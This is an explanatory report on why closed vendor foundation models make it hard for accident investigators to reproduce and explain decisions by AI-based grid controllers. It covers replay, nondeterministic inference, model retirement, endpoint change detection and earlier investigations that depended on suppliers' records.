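# Closed vendor foundation models as an obstacle to accident investigation

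## Infrastructure controllers built on a vendor's model, and what an accident investigation asks of them

An infrastructure controller is software that proposes or carries out control actions on a physical service such as a power grid, railway or water system. Some engineers now build these controllers from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and meant to be adapted to many tasks. The vendor is the company that trains and supplies the model, and the operator is the body that runs the infrastructure and deploys the controller. If the controller contributes to an accident, investigators will want to know why it decided as it did. The answer may depend partly on the operator's own work on the model, which the operator can usually show them, and partly on what the vendor did earlier. The operator cannot show them the vendor's training data and records or, often, the model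 itself, because it has never had them.

For now, this difficulty is mostly a future one. The well-documented examples of such controllers in power grids are nearly all research systems or tools that assist human staff.

### How a foundation model becomes a controller

A model of this kind is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine what it computes. Training adjusts these weights. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of stages that the leading language models share.

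It begins with pretraining. The vendor splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Write θ for the weights, D for the body of text and w<sub>t</sub> for the token at position t. Pretraining then looks for weights that make the following sum small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{w \in D} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

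The sum is small when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that come next. Nothing in the expression refers to physics. As Rojas and colleagues point out, a model can do well by this measure and still produce a fluent power generation schedule that violates Kirchhoff's laws, which govern currents and voltages in circuits.

After pretraining, a model continues text well but follows instructions unreliably, so the vendor trains it further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with good answers. The vendor then adjusts it towards responses that people prefer or that an automatic checker marks as correct. Vendor training consists of pretraining and these later stages, and the base model is the model the vendor delivers.

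The operator then fine-tunes the base model, which means training it further on the operator's own data, such as past switching decisions. (One of the vendor's stages also has "fine-tuning" in its name, but it involves different data and different people.) Fine-tuning changes the weights in much the same way as the vendor's training, so the finished controller has no separate region that holds what the operator taught it unless the operator arranged for one. The operator can do this with an adapter, a small set of added weights that holds the result of fine-tuning and that an engineer can later remove from the base model. It also helps to save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive moments of a training run.

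The terms of access determine how much of this an operator can do. Rojas and colleagues divide the leading language models into proprietary families, which customers use through a vendor-managed service, and open-weight families, which customers can run on their own machines. They recommend open weights where operational data must stay on the utility's network.

### Controllers in the research literature

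Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, built a controller on a closed vendor model to address a problem that arises when utilities switch off transmission lines in dangerous weather to avoid starting wildfires. The power those lines carried shifts to other lines, some of which may overload. Electricity divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, regardless of how much each path can safely carry. Opening (disconnecting) another line can therefore draw power away from an overloaded neighbour, but a badly chosen opening pushes more power onto it.

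Finding the best lines to open is a slow optimization problem, and Chehade and Zhu trained a language model to imitate the optimizer. They started from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and worked through the vendor's fine-tuning service, so they never held the weights. They prepared 200 simulated shutoffs, some for training and some for testing. For each one the optimizer chose the openings that minimized

$$\sum_{g} c_g P_g + \gamma \sum_{i} P_i^{s}$$

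The first term is the cost of running the generators, and the second is a penalty, at rate γ, on unmet demand. The optimizer could open at most three extra lines. The model learned to take a short text summary of each scenario and give the optimizer's answer in a rigid format that names the lines to open.

The optimizer used a simplified, linear approximation of the grid that ignores voltage, so a model that imitates it ignores voltage too. Chehade and Zhu therefore added a second round of training. They sampled several plans from the model for each scenario, calculated the resulting voltages with the full equations for alternating current, and assembled 440 pairs in which one plan scored clearly better than the other. With the settings they used, a plan's score was the gap between actual and nominal voltage, summed over every node of the grid. Preference training then made the better plan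 in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

The model only proposes plans. Ordinary software rejects any plan that breaks the required format, opens a line that is already out of service, or opens more lines than allowed. A simulation can then test how the remaining plans would affect the grid. In one mode, the model generates several candidates and the software keeps the best one that passes, or takes no action if none pass.

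Chehade and Zhu tested this on a standard simulated grid of 118 nodes, so it remains research. Plans from the base model failed the full physical calculation in half of the scenarios, and fine-tuning reduced the failure rate to single-digit percentages. Fewer than 200 examples changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but its ability to read a scenario and write a structured reply came from the vendor, so both the vendor's training and the fine-tuning contributed to every plan the fine-tuned model produced. A small conventional neural network, trained on the same examples with no vendor involved, failed least often. It did make some very bad decisions, and its typical voltage score was worse than the preference-trained model's. Still, an operator who expects to have to explain an accident one day has some reason to ask what the foundation model adds.

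Some foundation models work with data other than language. For *GridSFM*, Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 15 million weights, tiny by current standards, on 54 grid layouts of 500 to 4,000 nodes. The network estimates the cheapest workable generator settings from a grid's layout, line data and loads. An engineer can adapt it to a grid outside that set by fine-tuning it on 100 solved cases, which takes less than 80 minutes on a single graphics processor. The team did this for grids of 6,470 and 10,000 nodes. The estimates can be used for quick screening or as a starting point for a conventional solver, which then needed about 7.5 times fewer iterations on one Texas test grid. GridSFM is a research system, and its role in these uses is advisory. It would also be easy to investigate, because Bhan and colleagues released the models, data and code.

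State Grid, the company that runs most of China's grid, funded *Large Language Model as An Operator* (2025), in which Yang, Lin and colleagues used a language model to set voltage-control equipment a day in advance: the adjustable transformer at a substation and banks of capacitors along the lines. They used Alibaba's Qwen-Plus without changing its weights. Their software searches a small store of past cases for those most like the next day's forecast and adds them to the prompt. Over 30 simulated test days, voltages were outside their limits 0.139% of the time, compared with 12.5% with no control and 13.3% when the model worked without the past cases.

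Nearly everything useful in that controller came from the operator and is stored as text that a person can read. An investigator could delete one stored case and see whether the schedule changes. No test that simple is possible once the operator's examples have been used to train the model's weights. The controller has so far run only in simulation, but the published design has no step at which a person approves the schedule, so in service it would act on the schedule without approval.

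Cheng, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their model in *A large language model for advanced power dispatch*. Their system, GAIA, is a research assistant for dispatchers, the staff who direct the flow of power from the control room. Its tasks include adjusting operations, monitoring the grid and restarting it after a total outage.

### What operators have put into service

AI use has advanced more slowly in control rooms than in the literature. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that wider use is held back because they cannot audit some outputs. One expert told her that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

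In the United States, the more ambitious work is still being tested. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are evaluating tools to help grid staff handle fast-moving emergencies such as wildfire shutoffs. The researchers say they aim to augment human oversight. ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model* covers a three-year, $14.2 million federal award for a grid foundation model. The partners include Con Edison, National Grid and the New York Power Authority, with Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services on the technology side.

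Chinese operators have gone further. China Daily (2025) describes Qihang, an assistant at State Grid's company in the city of Jiaxing that detects faults, drafts work tickets and helps dispatchers make decisions. On 30 July 2025, a dispatcher used it to deal with a tripped line hours after a typhoon made landfall. After a pilot in one city, the company began extending it to other county-level subsidiaries. Qihang's role is advisory, and China Daily does not name the model it runs on. A promotional piece by CRI (2025) says State Grid has its own trillion-parameter foundation model, Guangming, which is used at headquarters and 27 provincial subsidiaries and covers six areas of business, including grid operation.

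At least one pilot system acts on live equipment. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that when solar output surged in Xinchang County on 12 June 2026, a dispatch agent ordered hydropower units to halt and changed the operating mode of five lines. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and Xinhua mentions no foundation model.

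Some controllers therefore act on a live grid, and some foundation models advise the people who run one, but none of these accounts describes an operator that has fine-tuned a closed vendor model and lets it switch live equipment. Gao Hongchao, who works on China's national research project for virtual power plants, gives one reason in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*: grid companies mostly use AI to assist decisions because current legislation provides no way to assign responsibility for the tools' errors. This may change, since Dialogue Earth also notes an official Chinese goal of embedding at least five specialized language models deeply in the power grid, power generation and other fields by 2027.

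None of these accounts reports an accident traced to such a controller, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because companies and research teams publish to announce systems, and operators need records to trace an accident to a controller. Most utilities lack those records, according to Wilden's expert. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* also raises the possibility that a grid AI makes a harmful decision and leaves no way to understand its reasoning or fix the problem.

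### What a safety investigation is for

Safety investigators work to prevent future accidents. In the United Kingdom, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) looks for the causes of an accident and any other factors that contributed to it or made the outcome worse, including how an organization manages its work. It does not assign blame or liability, or prosecute. Its investigators interview witnesses, run tests, analyse data, and use reconstructions and computer simulations. RAIB says a full investigation usually takes nine to twelve months and leads to recommendations.

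The power sector investigates large failures in a similar way. After Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, a panel of 49 experts investigated, with chairs from two grid companies that the blackout had not affected. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, says the investigation aimed to analyse the sequence of events, understand the root causes and recommend improvements. The panel had already published a factual report, and WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* reproduces its notice that the report does not allocate liability or responsibility to any party. Enforcement stayed with the competent authorities.

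The panel found several interacting causes. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differing voltage regulation practices, rapid drops in output, generator disconnections, and uneven means of stabilizing the system. In an accident involving an AI controller, the controller's decision would probably also be one factor among several. Investigators would need to show what the model contributed, in enough detail to guide changes, but not that it was the cause.

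Four questions follow from these aims.

1. What did the controller decide? Investigators cannot set out the sequence of events without the exact input, the version of the model, its output, the result of any automatic check and the response of the staff.

2. Can the decision be reproduced? Reconstruction is an ordinary tool of investigation, and its counterpart here is replay: running the recorded inputs of the accident through the same model version and software. Language models commonly choose each token partly at random, so a single run may give a different answer. Investigators may have to run the case many times and count how often the faulty decision returns. Whether they can do so at all depends on what access the vendor allows.

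3. What in its making caused it? "The model got it wrong" gives nobody anything to repair. A useful recommendation has to point to something in the training, such as a set of misleading examples, and to whoever is able to correct it.

4. Where else is the same fault present? A recommendation prevents a repeat only if it reaches every place where a repeat could happen. A fault in the operator's examples affects the controllers that the operator trained on them. A fault from vendor training may be present in every controller that anyone has built on the same base model.

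The fourth question depends heavily on the third, because investigators who cannot tell which stage of training a fault came from will not know whom to warn.

### An invented example: the line that should have stayed closed

The following case is invented, and neither the utility nor the accident exists. The design borrows from Chehade and Zhu.

A utility in a dry region fine-tunes a closed vendor model to propose which power lines to open during wildfire shutoffs. It trains the model through the vendor's service and never holds the weights. Each training example pairs a summary of a past situation with the line openings that the utility's own optimizer chose. The summaries in Chehade and Zhu's system leave out numerical quantities, but this utility's summaries include forecast demand and air temperature. Software checks every proposal, and control-room staff then accept or refuse it.

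One August afternoon the temperature reaches 41°C. The utility has already switched off two lines because of the fire risk, and the controller proposes switching off another, line A. Line A is carrying 90 megawatts, and its neighbours, lines B and C, are carrying 100 megawatts each. If A is switched off, its load will divide evenly between them and each will carry 145. The checking software passes the plan because 145 is below the standard rating of 150 megawatts. But lines can safely carry less in great heat, and the limit that afternoon is 130. The staff accept the proposal, when the controller should have proposed switching off no more lines. Lines B and C overload, protective equipment disconnects them one after the other, and a district loses power.

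Investigators can settle much of this from the utility's own records. The fixed rating in the checking software contributed to the accident, and perhaps so did the few seconds the staff had to object. It is harder to explain why the controller proposed opening line A when its input included the temperature. Perhaps most of the utility's examples came from cooler months, when opening the line was often correct. Perhaps vendor training gave the base model a tendency, such as acting rather than leaving things alone, that fine-tuning failed to remove. Or perhaps the proposal resulted only because both were present.

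The utility can hand over its fine-tuning examples, its log of summaries and proposals, and the name of the model version the vendor served, but it has no copy of the vendor's training data or training logs. Other utilities are running controllers built on the same base model, and whether they should switch those controllers off before the next hot afternoon depends on which explanation is right.

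## What the vendor withholds, and whether the faulty decision can be run again

The investigators in the invented case want to know why the controller proposed opening line A. They could face three obstacles, and the vendor's cooperation would remove only one.

A vendor withholds information when it has the information but does not share it. Suppose the vendor's later training used raters' comparisons of pairs of answers, and the raters tended to prefer answers that proposed an action to answers that advised leaving things alone. If the vendor still has the comparisons, it can give investigators a copy, and they can count how often the raters preferred action.

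Information is lost if nobody has it, because nobody recorded it or somebody deleted it. If the vendor had deleted the comparisons after training, neither goodwill nor a court order could recover them. Someone would have had to decide before the accident to keep them.

Information is uninterpretable if investigators have it but do not know how to get the answer from it. Model weights are the usual example. An engineer with a downloaded model can print every weight and follow every multiplication that led to the words "open line A". That is a complete account of the computation, but nobody has a reliable method for working out from it why a temperature of 41°C had so little effect on the output.

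Whether a model is uninterpretable depends on the question. Investigators may be unable to tell from the weights why the model made a proposal, but the weights are enough to find out whether it would make the proposal again. Information that a vendor withholds can also be lost, since the vendor may delete an old model version during months of negotiation over access.

### Four ways to hold a model

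In the most closed arrangement, the operator uploads its examples, the vendor fine-tunes the base model and hosts the result on its own machines, and the operator receives a name to which it can send requests. Chehade and Zhu built their line-switching controller this way. The operator keeps its examples, the settings it chose and its own log, but it never holds the base weights. It may not hold the adapter either, or even know whether the vendor stores the result as one. A Microsoft notice suggests that customers who move to another service can take their data but have to repeat the training. It invites new customers to move their training data to Microsoft's Foundry service and fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, there with the code they already use for OpenAI.

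A vendor can also install a sealed model on the operator's premises, encrypting the weights so that the operator can run the model but not read them. The operator then decides when the version changes, and no other customer shares the machine. The operator's options after an accident depend on the licence, for example on whether the decryption key expires and whether the operator may run the model without its adapter.

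When a model's weights can be downloaded, as with Meta's Llama models, the operator can keep its own copy for as long as it likes. It does its own fine-tuning and can store the adapter and every checkpoint. The vendor usually keeps its training data and training logs private.

A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo models with their weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

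The table compares these arrangements on the four questions of an accident investigation. The entries apply when the operator is careful and the vendor gives no special help.

| Arrangement | What did the controller decide? | Can the decision be reproduced? | What in its making caused it? | Where else is the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, fine-tuned through the vendor's service | The operator's log shows inputs, outputs and the version name | Only while the vendor serves that version, and perhaps not exactly | The operator's examples are open; vendor training is closed | The vendor can list its customers; the operator cannot |
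| Sealed weights on the operator's premises | As above, plus the local software and hardware | Yes, while the licence and the machine last | As above, plus whatever tests the licence allows | The vendor can list its customers |
| Downloadable weights, no training data | Full local log | Yes, if the operator kept the version, adapter and software | Investigators can test the model with and without the adapter; vendor data and logs are closed | Nobody has a full list of users, but anyone can test the base model |
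| Fully open model | Full local log | Yes, on the same condition | Vendor data and checkpoints are open, but their link to the decision may be uninterpretable | Nobody has a full list of users, but anyone can test the base model |

The closed arrangements have an advantage in the last column. OpenAI emails a model's active customers when it plans to retire the model, and it could send them a safety warning the same way. Once people have downloaded, copied and fine-tuned a set of weights, nobody can reach all the people using them.

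### The operator's view and the investigator's view

An investigator may be able to see more than the operator, or less. Some investigators have legal powers to demand records that a vendor would never show a customer. But an operator may have received technical documents that it agreed to keep confidential, and a vendor's terms of service may restrict the tests an outsider can run.

In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration argued that the degree of outside access should depend on the question being investigated. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully, while other inquiries may require the model's components, its data or the records of design decisions. The agency also listed the risks of access: researchers may face legal claims, vendors may lose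 trade secrets or weaken their controls against misuse, and people may lose privacy if their data is in the files. A vendor can reduce the security risk by keeping the model in house and letting outsiders send requests through a controlled interface.

That last option suits replay rather well. To find out whether the controller would propose opening line A again, investigators need to run the model, but it doesn't matter whose machine it runs on. The vendor could even run the recorded inputs itself while they watch, though they would have to trust the vendor's claim that this was the same model as on the day of the accident.

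### Running the recorded case again

A replay has five ingredients.

1. The investigators need the complete input. This includes the operator's standing instructions to the model and any past cases that its software added, as well as the summary of the grid. A vendor or host may also add instructions of its own that the operator never sees. In 2025, changes to such hidden instructions altered the behaviour of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X three times, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recount.

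2. They need the exact version of the base model. Vendors commonly offer a dated name that should always refer to the same model, and sometimes a general name that they can point at a newer one. If the operator's log has only the general name, it may not identify the weights that produced the decision.

3. They need the adapter, or the vendor's name for the fine-tuned version. An operator that fine-tunes again every season will have several, and has to know which was in service.

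4. They need the sampling settings. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has only two possible continuations, "open line A" and "open nothing", and the first scores 0.1 higher. At a temperature of 1, the model proposes opening the line about 52% of the time, and at a temperature of 0.1, about 73%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Where the software chooses at random, investigators also need the seed, the number that starts its random number generator.

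5. They need the serving software and hardware, because the same weights can give slightly different scores on another type of processor or under another version of the software. Even the number of processors matters. Large models often run on several graphics processors at once, and Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, note that splitting the work among a different number of them can change the output.

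With these, the investigators send the model the input, pass its answer through the same checking software as on the day, and compare the result with the log. They can then change one thing at a time, such as entering 25°C instead of 41°C. An operator using a hosted model can supply the first four ingredients, apart from any instructions the vendor added, but only the vendor can supply the fifth.

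### Why identical requests can give different answers

Hosted models often give different answers to the same request even at a temperature of zero, where there is no random choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured and explained this variation. The lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and further differences followed.

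The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums of this kind.

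Serving software processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and it divides up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. When the server is busy, the batch is larger, the software adds the numbers in a different order, and the scores change very slightly. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a customer does not know who else is using it. After an accident, the size of the batch that contained the controller's request is probably lost unless the vendor logged it.

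A controller's proposal to open line A takes only a few tokens, and tiny changes in the scores will not alter it if one option is clearly ahead. But if "open line A" and "open nothing" scored almost the same, the number of other customers online at that moment may have determined which one the model proposed. Investigators would want to know that the scores were this close, since it means the model had no firm basis for either choice.

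Reproducing a close decision can also take many runs. If a faulty proposal came up as rarely as "New York City" did, in 8 cases out of 1,000, investigators would need about 373 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Runs on a quiet server at night would not be independent, because the batch would be small each time. They might all return the harmless answer, and investigators might wrongly conclude that the log was mistaken.

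Engineers know how to remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The new routines are slower. In a test of 1,000 requests on a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds and the improved version of the new routines took 42. The team behind SGLang, a widely used serving program, adopted the approach within weeks, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown in SGLang at about 34%. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to models that run on different numbers of processors.

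vLLM, another common serving program, has a mode of this kind too. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode was still in beta in November 2026, but its developers had verified it on several dozen models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo, and it also fixes the order of the sums in adapters.

The slowdown is harder to accept for a vendor with many customers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use the slower routines, and output falls by 56% for everyone in it. The paper suggests that this may be why such modes have mostly been used for debugging and verification. It proposes generating answers at full speed, checking the ones that need to be repeatable, and redoing any that fail. *CoRun* (2026) instead fills every batch to the same fixed size, so that the fast routines always add numbers in the same order.

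A repeatable mode, in which the model always gives the same answer to the same input, helps an investigation only if it was already on when the accident happened. If investigators switch it on afterwards, the answer they get may differ from the one the model gave in its ordinary mode on the day. The repeatable mode is slower, but that hardly matters for a controller that makes a few decisions an hour, so an operator running the model on its own machine has little reason to leave it off. An operator using a hosted model can turn it on only if the vendor offers it.

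### Versions that disappear

Vendors withdraw old models to free machines for new ones, and some of their notice periods are shorter than an accident investigation. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model.

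OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1-mini, the base model of Chehade and Zhu's controller, on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although its policy promises six for most models. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to send the controller a request through the standard service. Its makers could not retrain it there either, because existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform after 6 January 2027. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of one edition of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts that edition down.

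Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and requests to a retired model fail, according to its *Model deprecations*. Customers who reach its models through a cloud company may face different retirement dates. An undated version of the policy, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* on an older documentation site, gives at least six months' notice, so the period an operator read about when it chose a model may no longer apply. Google Cloud describes its retired versions as permanently deactivated.

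Retirement dates can also be hard to establish. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* record that in April 2026 Google changed the retirement date of its Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October 2026. A customer with a fine-tuned version of one of these models later reported in a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, that one Google page gave 20 October and that, according to another, Google had announced no date. The customer could not tell when the fine-tuned model would stop working.

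RAIB usually needs nine to twelve months for a full investigation. If a vendor announced the model's retirement the day after an accident, six months' notice would leave investigators without the model for at least the last three months of their work, and 60 days' notice would leave them without it for at least the last seven. They would do well to replay the decision several hundred times in the first week and keep all the outputs.

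An investigator whose request fails at least knows that the model is gone, but some hosts redirect the old name to a different model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party summary, reports that on 1 December 2026 Google announced retirements together with "automatic routing" for some Gemini models. If this means that requests for an older model will go to a newer one, an operator's software would keep working, but an investigator who used the old name would be testing a model that was not involved in the accident.

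A vendor can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses significantly in house, for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the first model to go through the full retirement process did so on 5 January 2026. Under this commitment, the base model may be withheld from an investigator, but it is not lost. The commitment includes no general promise of access, and it does not mention customers' fine-tuned versions or the serving software, without which nobody can repeat a decision exactly.

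OpenAI has made no such pledge on its retirement page, though it says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. It also withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then restored it when users objected (OpenAI, 2026). So the weights of a retired model may well exist for some time, but an operator that wants to rely on them needs a preservation clause in its contract.

### Checking whether it is still the same model

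A model can also change while its name stays the same. A host may save money by storing the weights with fewer digits, called quantization, or change the software around them. Some changes are mistakes. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues.

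Statistical tests can reveal such changes from outside. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a hosted model and from a trusted copy and asked whether both sets could have come from the same source. They measured how alike two answers are with a function k; a simple choice counts the positions at which both have the same token. If x and x′ are answers from the host, and y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy, the distance between the two sources is

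$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The test measures the distance between two sets of answers, one from each source. The distance is large when answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other. To judge whether it is too large to be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

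*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test usually failed to detect quantized versions of smaller models, and that a difference in serving software alone could produce a false result. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model, as does the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks where each of the host's answers ranks among many answers from the copy. No outsider has such a copy of a closed vendor model.

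An operator can compare a model's current behavior with its past behavior. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that the hosts reported for the first token of each answer and looked for lasting shifts in the averages. In the laboratory, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although small changes to an adapter were harder to detect. On the live endpoints, it flagged 37 suspected changes. When the team asked four of the companies about earlier cases, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

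Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models hosted by other companies. The team found no change in any of 19 OpenAI endpoints. This is mildly reassuring for operators that use a large vendor's dated versions, but those 19 records total only 6.9 years of observation, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace returned token probabilities, so they designed a test that needs just the text of the answers. It uses inputs for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A very small change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing. Of the 53 endpoints they monitored for 23 days, eight showed a lasting change. They confirmed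 one case using the host's public log. The host had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model.

Neither test can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the system that serves it, and a small shift in the answer to "x" is weak evidence about line A. More importantly, both tests need measurements from before the accident. An operator can afford to collect these, since hourly monitoring in the later study would have cost about half a dollar per endpoint a year on average. If the operator did not collect them, investigators cannot establish afterwards whether the model they are querying is the one that made the decision.

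### What open weights would settle

Open weights let the utility keep data on its own network and make replay much easier. An operator that stores the weights, the adapter and the serving software together can repeat a decision years later, even if the vendor has since retired the model. But the operator has to run the model itself. If it uses an open-weight model on somebody else's servers, it is exposed to the kind of unannounced change that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues observed most often.

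If the utility in the invented case had owned such a copy, its investigators could have rerun the August afternoon's decision a thousand times, varied the temperature and repeated the tests without the adapter. If they found that the base model already tended to open lines, that would be useful to other utilities. But they could not identify which of the vendor's data or training methods had caused this tendency, tell the vendor what to change, or judge whether its next model would have the same fault. IBM's *Inaccessible training data risk for AI* states, without offering evidence, that explanations are more limited and more likely to be wrong when the training data is inaccessible. Methods that estimate the influence of individual training examples need those examples as well as the weights.

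With a fully open model such as OLMo, the investigators could also search the training data for advice about switching off power lines, and test the saved checkpoints to see roughly when the leaning appeared. If it appeared between two checkpoints, they would have a list of the documents the model was trained on in that interval. The list might contain millions of documents, few of which would mention electricity.

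## Earlier investigations that depended on a supplier's records

Investigators asked suppliers for evidence about closed software long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In four of the five cases below, the evidence concerned conventional software or equipment, and the fifth case involved AI agents.

### The silent alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It began in Ohio, where alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had failed without the control-room staff noticing. The software was supposed to alert them when equipment failed or passed a safe limit. Its last valid alarm came at 14:14. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, and no alarm sounded. Because the staff trusted their screens, they discounted telephone calls about trouble on their own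 grid.

FirstEnergy had the failed computers and the people who had used them, but GE Energy, which had supplied the control system, had the source code. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how about six GE employees worked through roughly a million lines of it with the utility and the consultancy KEMA. GE led this search for the bug in its own product, although a US-Canadian government task force was investigating the blackout.

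After about eight weeks, the team found a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Two parts of the program had gained permission to write to the same record at the same moment, and the damaged record sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The two operations had to coincide within milliseconds, so the team could reproduce the crash in GE's laboratory only by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms. GE said its customers had run the system for more than three million hours without triggering the bug.

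FirstEnergy had last made a major update to its installation in 1998 and was not running the current release, but GE could still recreate the failure. GE could also identify where else the fault was present. It sent a correction to every customer with the system, more than 100 utilities, whether or not they were still paying for support.

Investigators did not determine whether FirstEnergy's main server failed at 14:41 because the alarm program had stalled, because data was piling up for terminals at remote sites, or both. They also did not determine why some of those terminals stopped while others kept working. Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* reported that, according to FirstEnergy's spokesman, the bug had never appeared before that day. The alarm software had failed before, but FirstEnergy's staff said it had never failed in this way. Only FirstEnergy and GE could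 find out whether the earlier failures were related to the one that day.

### Missing speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) covers a case in which the supplier cooperated fully and investigators still could not prove the cause. The line, in Wales, has no trackside signals. A computer in the control centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limits by radio. On the evening of 19 October 2017, this computer restarted automatically, as it did ten to twelve times a year when it encountered a situation its programmers had not foreseen. Each restart wiped the temporary speed limits from its memory, and a subsystem called GEST was supposed to reload them. This time GEST did not, but its screen showed the signallers that the limits had been loaded.

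Four trains ran without the speed limits the next morning. The fourth approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, which gave anyone crossing much less warning. Its driver reported a fault, and nobody was hurt.

Network Rail, which owns the line, had the equipment and its logs. Ansaldo STS, later part of Hitachi STS, had designed the system and held the software. RAIB reports that every organization cooperated freely, so RAIB did not have to rely on its legal powers. Hitachi built a replica of the control centre's system in its laboratory in France. Its engineers told RAIB how they planned to test the replica, ran the tests and reported their conclusions. RAIB then asked for more tests.

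Even the supplier did not fully understand its own product. Ansaldo had adapted GEST from software for a Spanish high-speed line, and little of the original design work could be found. Hitachi had to reverse-engineer the software to work out how it operated.

GEST ran several small programs side by side. One of them sent the speed limits to the signalling computer and updated the signallers' screen with the data that computer returned. When the engineers stopped this program in the tests, the replica failed as the railway had. The limits did not load, and the screen went on displaying the old information. No alarm sounded, because nothing monitored whether the program was running. The other failures the engineers considered would have caused an alert or left a log entry, and the surviving logs contained neither.

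The engineers also found one way the program could have stopped. GEST stored each speed limit in two formats under the same name. If the name was corrupted in one format, the program could not match the pair and stopped. A surviving log showed that all the limits had loaded correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September, so any corruption must have occurred in the following three weeks.

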